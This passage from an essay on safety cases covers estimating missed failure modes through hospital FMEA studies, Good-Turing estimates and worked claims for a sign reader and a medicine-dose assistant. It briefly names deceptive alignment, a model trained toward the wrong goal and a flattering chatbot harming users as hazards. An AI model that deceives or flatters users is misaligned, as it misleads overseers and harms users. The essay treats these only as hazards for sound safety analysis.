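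Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, studied two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust. In 2009 the teams had run separate FMEAs on how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Westgard (2012), in *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?*, summarises how far the teams agreed:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Found by both |
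|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |

The teams also disagreed completely about which five failures mattered most, and the second team's total risk score was almost four times the first team's.

The overlap between the two lists gives a rough idea of how much both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. In the same way, if the second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, it probably found about a third of all failures. The second team also listed 50 failures, which implies a total of 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147. The teams listed 83 different failures between them, so they would have missed about 64.

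The calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every failure was equally easy to find. The true total is higher than calculated if some failures are obvious to everyone and others to hardly anyone, and lower if the teams described the same failure in different words and nobody noticed.

Potts, Anderson and colleagues made a similar comparison in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), at a London service where pharmacists manage patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked on the same day with the same facilitators and the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA for six hours and listed 72 risks. The other spent two hours on SWIFT, in which facilitators ask "what if" questions about each step,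 and listed 61.

If partial matches count as half, the FMEA group found 37% of the SWIFT group's risks, and the SWIFT group found 32% of the FMEA group's. The FMEA group gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it wanted to analyse further, and the SWIFT group had no equivalent for seven of them. Potts and colleagues used the overlap to estimate a total of 190 risks, of which the two groups together had found about 110. Some of the difference may come from the methods and the time allowed rather than the people, but Potts and colleagues point out that structured methods are supposed to produce largely similar results with different participants.

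Both groups also overlooked most of the failures in communication with other services, particularly GPs, that earlier investigations had found to be a key problem. The diagram covered only the steps the service itself controlled, so spending more time on it probably wouldn't have helped.

Shebl and colleagues checked the antibiotic lists against incident reports that staff filed between January 2006 and January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions that specified the wrong route for getting the drug into the body.

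Both teams left out missed doses, a plain case of no output when one is due. This supports using the generic categories as prompts, since anyone who asked "what if the patient gets no dose?" would have written the row. Staff report only a small part of what goes wrong, so incident reports are a poor sample and 13 out of 22 is not a good estimate of the teams' coverage. But seven missed doses are enough to refute a claim that either list was complete.

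These were small groups with little time, and nine of the ten people in the warfarin study wanted more time. Engineers who spend months on an analysis may agree more closely. A developer can find out by giving a second team the same system description and counting the matches between the two analyses.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A coverage claim needs an estimate of how likely unlisted failures are. One way to get this estimate from past failures is a method that I. J. Good worked out with Alan Turing and published in 1953. The chance that the next failure is of a kind not yet seen is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures seen.

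To see why, suppose a log has 200 failures, and 18 of them are each the only one of their kind. If we remove each failure in turn and compare it with the other 199, we will find no other failure of its kind in 18 of the 200 cases.

Suppose the developer of the medicine-dose assistant, the chatbot that answers questions about paracetamol, runs a pilot and logs 200 failures. The figures are invented. The developer sorts the same failures in two ways:

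| Sorted into | Kinds seen | Kinds seen only once | Estimated chance that the next failure is of a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic categories | 4 | 0 | 0/200 = 0 |
| Specific failure modes | 60 | 18 | 18/200 = 9% |

The zero is correct but uninformative, because no failure of any assistant can fall outside the four cells. The 9% depends on the pilot results. It would have been 2% if only four kinds of failure had appeared once, and 40% if 80 had.

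A sample of 200 gives only a rough estimate. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation (2017)* shows that the method's worst-case average squared error is at most about 0.618/*n* for *n* items. With 200 failures, the typical error is therefore at most √(0.618/200), or about 5.6 percentage points. The true figure could easily be 5% or 14%.

The result also depends on how finely the developer sorts the failures. If the developer files each one under its exact wording, all 200 could be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) explain in *Blind-Spot Mass* that merging categories causes the opposite error by hiding gaps. They sorted recordings from wearable movement sensors into 14 activities, then split them by the sensor's tilt into 44 groups, and by intensity of movement into 78. With each split, a larger share of the recordings fell into groups with too few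 examples.

The developer therefore has to choose the level of detail before calculating anything. The rule that one control must handle every failure in a mode settles this fairly well. A failure is then new if no existing control would handle it, which is also one of the definitions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*.

That paper also deals with when to stop testing. A developer who checks the estimate every day and stops as soon as it looks good will tend to stop on a day when it looks good by chance. The paper's solution works like a gambling game. After each test, a gambler bets that the chance of a new kind of failure has fallen below a chosen threshold, winning a little when nothing new appears and losing more when something does. While the chance is still above the threshold, the odds are against the gambler, and the probability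 of ever turning £1 into £20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check the gambler's total as often as they like and stop when it reaches £20, with at most a 5% risk of stopping too early.

The researchers tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents. They had sorted the failures in these sessions into 538 categories. At the start, the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure was about 15%. The procedure needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance had fallen below 10%.

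These percentages are per session, but the assistant's 9% is per failure. If the pilot's 200 failures came from 10,000 conversations, the chance of a new kind of failure in the next conversation is 18/10,000, or 0.18%. A safety case should state whether its figure is per failure or per conversation.

### When the estimate stops working

The method assumes that future failures will come from the same mixture of situations as the logged ones. Suppose that only adults asking for themselves took part in the pilot, and the developer then opens the assistant to parents asking about their children. The log contains no mistakes about children's doses, so the estimate stays at 9% however common those mistakes turn out to be. Similarly, if the assistant later gains the ability to order medicines, the earlier estimate doesn't cover the new mistakes this makes possible.

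If the developer knows how the mixture will change, they can correct for it. Suppose parents make up 2% of pilot users but will make up 20% of users after release. The developer can give each conversation with a parent ten times its normal weight. But if there were no parents in the pilot, the developer has no such conversations to reweight. Deliberate attackers are a harder case, because they look for failures that the developer hasn't found.

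A related problem is that a new model may fail in ways its predecessor didn't. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulate a new model's deployment before release, check its responses for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimate how common the known kinds will be. They found that these estimates were informative about misbehaviour after release. The method should help when a new model serves familiar users, but less when the users are new too.

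The estimate also counts every failure equally. If 9% of an assistant's failures are unlisted, the assistant may be fairly safe if those failures are clumsy wording, but very dangerous if a few are recommendations of fatal doses. No amount of sampling can rule out a failure that is extremely rare and extremely harmful.

### How frontier AI developers justify their lists

Developers of frontier AI models usually choose a few risks to track and explain the choice, rather than estimate what they have missed. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI tracked a risk if the harm was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could already do, and either immediate or irreversible. These criteria are sensible for deciding where to spend effort, but a serious risk can stay off the tracked list because nobody knows how to measure it yet. OpenAI kept a separate list of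 such risks for further research.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published the same year, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a process for identifying other risks.

Safety cases for frontier AI tend to limit their lists by defining which harms count. Clymer and colleagues, for example, count harms that involve billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise this approach from the standpoint of safety engineering. They write that it is currently unclear which hazardous events a frontier AI developer should identify, and they ask who should decide. They also ask whether a model trained towards the wrong goal becomes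 a hazard only when the damage reaches the level Clymer and colleagues set. Such a threshold also leaves out smaller harms, such as the damage a flattering chatbot does to its users' mental health.

Feakins and colleagues also object that these cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In effect, the developer argues that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong with it. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. The break-ins of 2026 support their point, because the harm to outside companies happened during testing, which a safety case covering only the release would have left out.

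Feakins and colleagues recommend practices from other industries. Developers would identify hazards from the beginning of a project, record them in a log and revise it until they retire the system. A named person would be responsible for accepting any remaining risk. This is good advice, but a log contains only the hazards somebody has thought of. In their example, the top-level claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument covers deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities, which they say are two of many hazards. To support the top-level claim, a developer who copied the example would still need to claim that the list of hazards was complete.

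*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes a similar gap in published risk scenarios, which tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. It recommends that developers build comprehensive scenarios separately and use them as input to the safety case. Anthropic's claim in its August 2026 risk report that "Threat modeling is sufficient" at least puts the premise in writing, where reviewers can challenge it, but the claim is a search claim without an estimate of what the threat models miss.

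### A claim for the sign reader

The sign reader's analysts can do better, because its outputs are few and each has a correct value. With invented test results, their claim might read:

> The module's only outputs are a speed limit and a distance, which it sends to the cruise control. It runs on its own processor, so it cannot delay other software. A report is correct if it gives the limit that legally applies to a passenger car at that point, with a distance accurate to five metres, before the next image arrives. This claim covers public roads in this country, with a map no more than a month old. The module can report six limits or none, which gives 42 possible confusions. We have also considered late reports and wrong distances. The car obeys the map's limit whenever that is lower, which deals with reports that are too high, late or missing, or that place the sign too far away. A cap on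 braking deals with reports that are too low or place the sign too near. At roadworks, a separate detector returns speed control to the driver. After finalising this list, we logged 300 more failures in road tests, and these controls dealt with all of them. We are 95% confident that they would deal with at least 99% of failures in these conditions.

The 42 confusions are an enumeration claim, and the last paragraph is a coverage claim. The 99% figure is used because, if the controls missed 1% of failures, the chance of 300 in a row without a miss would be 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. The analysts had to finalize the list before logging those failures, because otherwise they could have written it to fit them. The test needs a lot of data, since a module that fails at one sign in 1,000 has to process about 300,000 signs to produce 300 failures.

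A reviewer could object that the map can't help, just as it can't at roadworks, if the authorities lower a limit from 50 to 30 and the module reads the new sign as 50 before the next map update. The analysts could reply by testing on roads where the limit has just changed, or by having the car slow down wherever the sign's position or appearance differs from the map's record. Until they do, the claim is weakest where drivers are most likely to rely on the camera.

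### A claim for the medicine-dose assistant

The developer of the assistant can write a claim with the same parts:

> The assistant can only show text on the user's screen, so it cannot order medicines or contact anyone. An answer is correct if it agrees with the approved leaflet, given the age, weight, illnesses and other medicines of the person who will take the dose. This claim covers adults in Britain who ask about paracetamol for themselves. We have listed 60 failure modes, each with one control. For example, the assistant asks for the user's age before it gives a dose, and checks any other medicines against a database. If the user has already taken more than the daily maximum, a fixed rule replaces the answer with advice to get urgent medical help. We estimate that 9% of failures will be of kinds not on this list. Pharmacists review 1% of conversations to catch these, and we can switch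 the assistant off within an hour.

This claim is much more useful than "all failure modes identified", and the limit on what the assistant can do is easy to check. The rest of the claim is weaker than the sign reader's, even though it is worded just as precisely.

The context depends on what users say. A parent can enter their own age and give the tablets to a child, and the rule about overdoses works only if the user mentions the tablets already taken. Two pharmacists may also disagree about whether an answer that omits a warning is a failure under the specification, and the count of 18 rare kinds would change with their judgement.

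The biggest weakness is the unlisted 9% of failures. Suppose the assistant answers a million questions a month and gets one in 500 wrong. About 180 of the 2,000 monthly failures would then be of unlisted kinds. Pharmacists who review 1% of conversations would see about two of these, after the users had read the answers. The sign reader's braking cap works whatever the cause of a low reading, but the assistant's users have no comparable protection from an unforeseen wrong answer about a medicine.

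The developer could limit the assistant to choosing among approved leaflets, which would make it less useful but allow an enumeration claim. Otherwise, the developer has to argue in the safety case that about 180 unforeseen mistakes a month are acceptable. The 9% figure can't support that argument without evidence of how severe the mistakes would be.

### Whether such claims are worth making

A sceptic could conclude that completeness claims are worthless because, as Holloway told the nuclear regulators, nobody can show that a list of specific failures is complete. A claim that sounds complete may also stop people looking for more failures. Feakins and colleagues report a related criticism by Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They also describe the danger of "paper safety", in which a safety case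 becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

A safety case depends on the claim that every failure has been found, even if it leaves that claim out. Writing the claim down lets reviewers challenge it, though sceptics are right to doubt the claim on its own.

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues propose splitting a safety case into two linked arguments. The safety argument explains how the design controls each hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for believing each step of the safety argument and lists what the analysts don't know. For the sign reader, the braking cap belongs in the safety argument and the 300 test failures belong in the confidence argument. Separating the two makes it harder for an analyst to hide a weak completeness claim behind strong evidence about the controls.

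Bloomfield and Rushby go further by asking analysts to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim or a step in the argument might be wrong. The analysts record each one, then either refute it with evidence, change the argument or accept it openly as a remaining doubt. For the sign reader, the record might include:

| Defeater | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The module might send something other than a limit and a distance | The receiving software rejects every other message, and testers have tried to get round it | Refuted |
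| The map and the module might both be wrong at a new sign | Monthly map updates shorten the period of risk | Remaining doubt |
| The 300 failures might not resemble next winter's | The tests included only one winter | Remaining doubt, to review in spring |

The list of defeaters may be incomplete too. Bloomfield and Rushby aim for a case so thorough that no new information would change the decision, but nobody can prove that a case has reached that point. Analysts can ask people with no stake in the release to look for defeaters, and record how long they searched and what they found. The result is another search claim, with the weaknesses that the hospital studies found, so it works best alongside a test that can fail, such as the one using the 300 logged failures.
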